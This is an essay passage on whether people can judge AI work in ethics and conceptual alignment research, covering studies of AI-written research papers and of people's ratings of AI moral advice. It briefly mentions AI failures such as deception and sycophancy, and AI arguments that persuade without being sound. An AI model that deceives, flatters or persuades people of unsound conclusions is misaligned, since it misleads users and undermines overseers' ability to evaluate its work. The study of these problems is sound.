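Ethics might still be an exception, because every field in the sample would be one where people can check the answers. When a program can mark a model's work, developers can reward the model automatically, so models may have improved most in the fields where we can measure them. A record from those fields would then make an AI look better at ethics than it is. Carlsmith thinks such training might eventually produce abilities general enough to carry over, but that this might take much more powerful and dangerous systems.

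Recent models are uneven. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve at a complicated board game over 30 attempts, although they could keep notes on what they had learned. They also note that leading models still missed some trick questions on the SimpleBench test while getting nearly full marks on much more technical tests.

Models have made strange mistakes in ethics too. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' choices in moral dilemmas could change when the researchers renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models that favoured inaction more strongly than people do and had a systematic yes–no bias that people didn't share. A model that leaned towards "no" might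 tell a nurse both that she shouldn't report a colleague and that she shouldn't keep quiet. We don't need to know what she ought to do to see that this advice is useless. Newer models may do better, but people would have to test them on ethics to find out, since they couldn't infer it from high marks in mathematics.

### Judging the reasoning

Someone who can't check a conclusion can examine the argument for it. Suppose an AI argues as follows.

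1. It is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit.
2. A certain way of keeping hens causes them great suffering, and its only benefit is to make eggs a penny cheaper.
3. A penny is a small benefit.
4. So this way of keeping hens is wrong.

Anyone can check that the conclusion follows from the premises. Vets and accountants can investigate the second premise. But nobody has an independent check on the first, and a farmer who is sure he does nothing wrong may reject it because he rejects the conclusion. That can be reasonable, since a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. But his reasoning is again circular, because he is judging the argument by what he already believed about its conclusion.

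Long arguments are a further problem, because a judge who approves the steps one at a time could easily end up too confident in the whole argument. If an argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 36%.

Carlsmith considers these difficulties in research on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Researchers can evaluate much of this work by experiment, or sometimes by mathematical proof. He calls the rest *conceptual*, because people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing about it. His definition depends on how people check the work, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because others could test its predictions.

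Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, given their persistent disagreements about philosophy, politics and the future. But he notes that analytic philosophers often agree about whether an argument is original or an objection is forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion. So they might recognise an AI's good work without knowing whether its answer was true.

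He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi because this suspect probably couldn't have invented it. If the suspect were far more intelligent, the same alibi would be weaker evidence. Similarly, a subtle argument from an AI is less impressive if the AI could have written an equally subtle one for the opposite conclusion.

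Carlsmith suggests inserting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether help from AI lets them do better. This would give researchers known answers in a field that has few. But it wouldn't test whether people can recognise a true premise that most of them reject.

He is cautiously optimistic because AI could first do a lot of experimental research on how to evaluate the rest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar plan that starts with AI agents writing code and running experiments, but gives a less hopeful assessment.

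The computer scientist Wei Dai has long worried about AI's philosophical competence. In posts on the forum LessWrong, he has argued that we understand much less about why philosophical reasoning works than about why scientific reasoning works, so we don't know how to train an AI to be good at philosophy or how to tell whether we have succeeded. An AI could become much better at engineering and persuasion than at philosophy, and people would then face new philosophical questions faster than they could answer them. People have made some progress in philosophy without a theory of how they do it, and an AI might too, but we would still have trouble telling its progress from a convincing imitation.

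### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI handles open-ended research. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent that used Claude Opus 4.8 and could run its own experiments. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

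One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to raise an alarm when a certain kind of model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the correct answers.

The agents did the programming and ran hundreds of experiments with little help, but the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of technical errors. Even people who study AI for a living had misjudged which parts of the work would be hard for the agents.

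The table gives some of the reviewers' objections and how somebody could check them.

| Objection | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The agent tried a few warning signals and concluded that none could work | Logic, since a few failures can't rule out every signal |
| The alarm it recommended repeated earlier work | Compare it with the earlier papers |
| It wrote its own version of a rival method whose code was public | Run the public code |
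| It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Have people rate the text without the word list |
| It seemed to have picked the five main traits by hand | Repeat the experiment with other traits |
| The results were of limited interest | None |

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on alarms, agreed from experience that the particular signals didn't work, but called its general conclusion "a huge leap". Someone who knew nothing about the subject could see this fault in the logic. Another objection was based on the paper's own numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the recommended alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real data.

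Most of the other objections could be checked too, but deciding how much they mattered took judgement. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, found it unclear what problem the work would solve. He added that it missed the point of his own team's paper, though he said he wouldn't put that in a review. An agent with a better approach than his might have received the same complaint. The comparison with drawing lots suggests how much reviewers can differ on such matters.

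The agents also had AI reviewers. One of them saw only the finished paper, raised many of the same objections, and never recommended accepting a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether this reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers deserved rejection. They could find out by giving it good papers too.

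Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The team disclosed this and published the reviews. When they gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes.

AI agents have done better on work that can be scored numerically. Anthropic reports that its agents found a training method that reduced failures such as deception and sycophancy more than experienced researchers' ideas did. Inspecting the reasoning is more useful for rejecting bad research than for identifying the best, because a paper can pass every check in the table and still not be worth reading.

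### People's ratings of AI moral advice

People can also say whether they accept an answer. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

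These raters weren't experts, and experts might have noticed subtler faults. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore also asked business students and a panel of academics and clergy. They used 20 dilemmas that the same column had published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. When people chose between the two pieces of advice without knowing who wrote them, they picked the AI's more often.

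| Group | Chose the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the first result differed clearly from an even split, and just 11 academics and clergy made these choices. But there was no sign that the experts saw through the AI's advice.

Meincke and colleagues measured the quality of advice by how useful people found it or how often they preferred it, which applies premise 2 to ethics. The results are good evidence of perceived moral expertise, but actual moral expertise would mean giving advice that is right, or at least better supported, whatever people think of it. People might prefer a well-written letter even if it recommends something cruel.

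Style can affect how people rate answers. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those written by people. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that undergraduates wrote the human evaluations and attributes the result to style.

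People's beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect how they judge it. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with justifications they thought a human had written, regardless of who had written them. In a larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 72.6% of participants preferred human advice before reading any. After reading both pieces of advice, 53.2% of those who knew the sources preferred the human advice, compared with 46.3% of those who didn't. In PsyPost's report, a researcher named Maier warns that compelling answers aren't necessarily sound. This concern is more serious because AI is skilled at persuasion.

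None of these ratings followed long reflection. A better test would be to give people a week, show them the strongest objections, and see whether they still accepted the advice. Researchers could also vary the order of the arguments. If people's final verdicts depended on which argument they read first, their acceptance would be weak evidence that the advice was good.

An AI can be useful here even if nobody trusts its verdicts, because recognising a missed consideration is easier than thinking of it. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the view that AI advisers should help people examine dilemmas instead of ruling on them. If an AI points out that the older kidney patient is raising a grandchild alone, the doctors can confirm the fact and decide whether it matters.

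### When agreement may be the right standard

For some questions, such as what counts as polite in a village, people's shared beliefs may determine the right answer. Similarly, *constructivist* philosophers think that moral truths depend on what people would accept after suitable reflection. If they are right, agreement after such reflection is the right standard for moral answers, and an AI that predicted it well would know a great deal about ethics.

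But even on this view, matching people's present beliefs isn't enough, because some of those beliefs wouldn't survive reflection. People may also reflect carefully and still disagree. A constructivist then has to say whose agreement counts, or accept that different answers are right for different groups.

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. They say that slavery was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it. Constructivists can reply that slaveholders hadn't reflected properly, and that the enslaved people's judgement counted too. Realists then ask about a cruel person whose values are perfectly consistent and would survive any amount of reflection. Some constructivists accept that he would be making no mistake by his own standards, which realists find hard to believe.

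In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Agreement can't settle which view is true unless we already know that agreement is the right standard for this question.

The anti-realist view also doesn't apply to every question that is hard to check. Voters may decide how much unemployment they would accept for lower inflation, but their agreement can't determine how a different policy would have affected either.

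Suppose nearly everyone still rejected the AI's view about the kidney after years of reflection. A constructivist would normally conclude the AI was wrong. A realist could say the AI might still be right, but would have little to support its view except arguments people had already considered and rejected.
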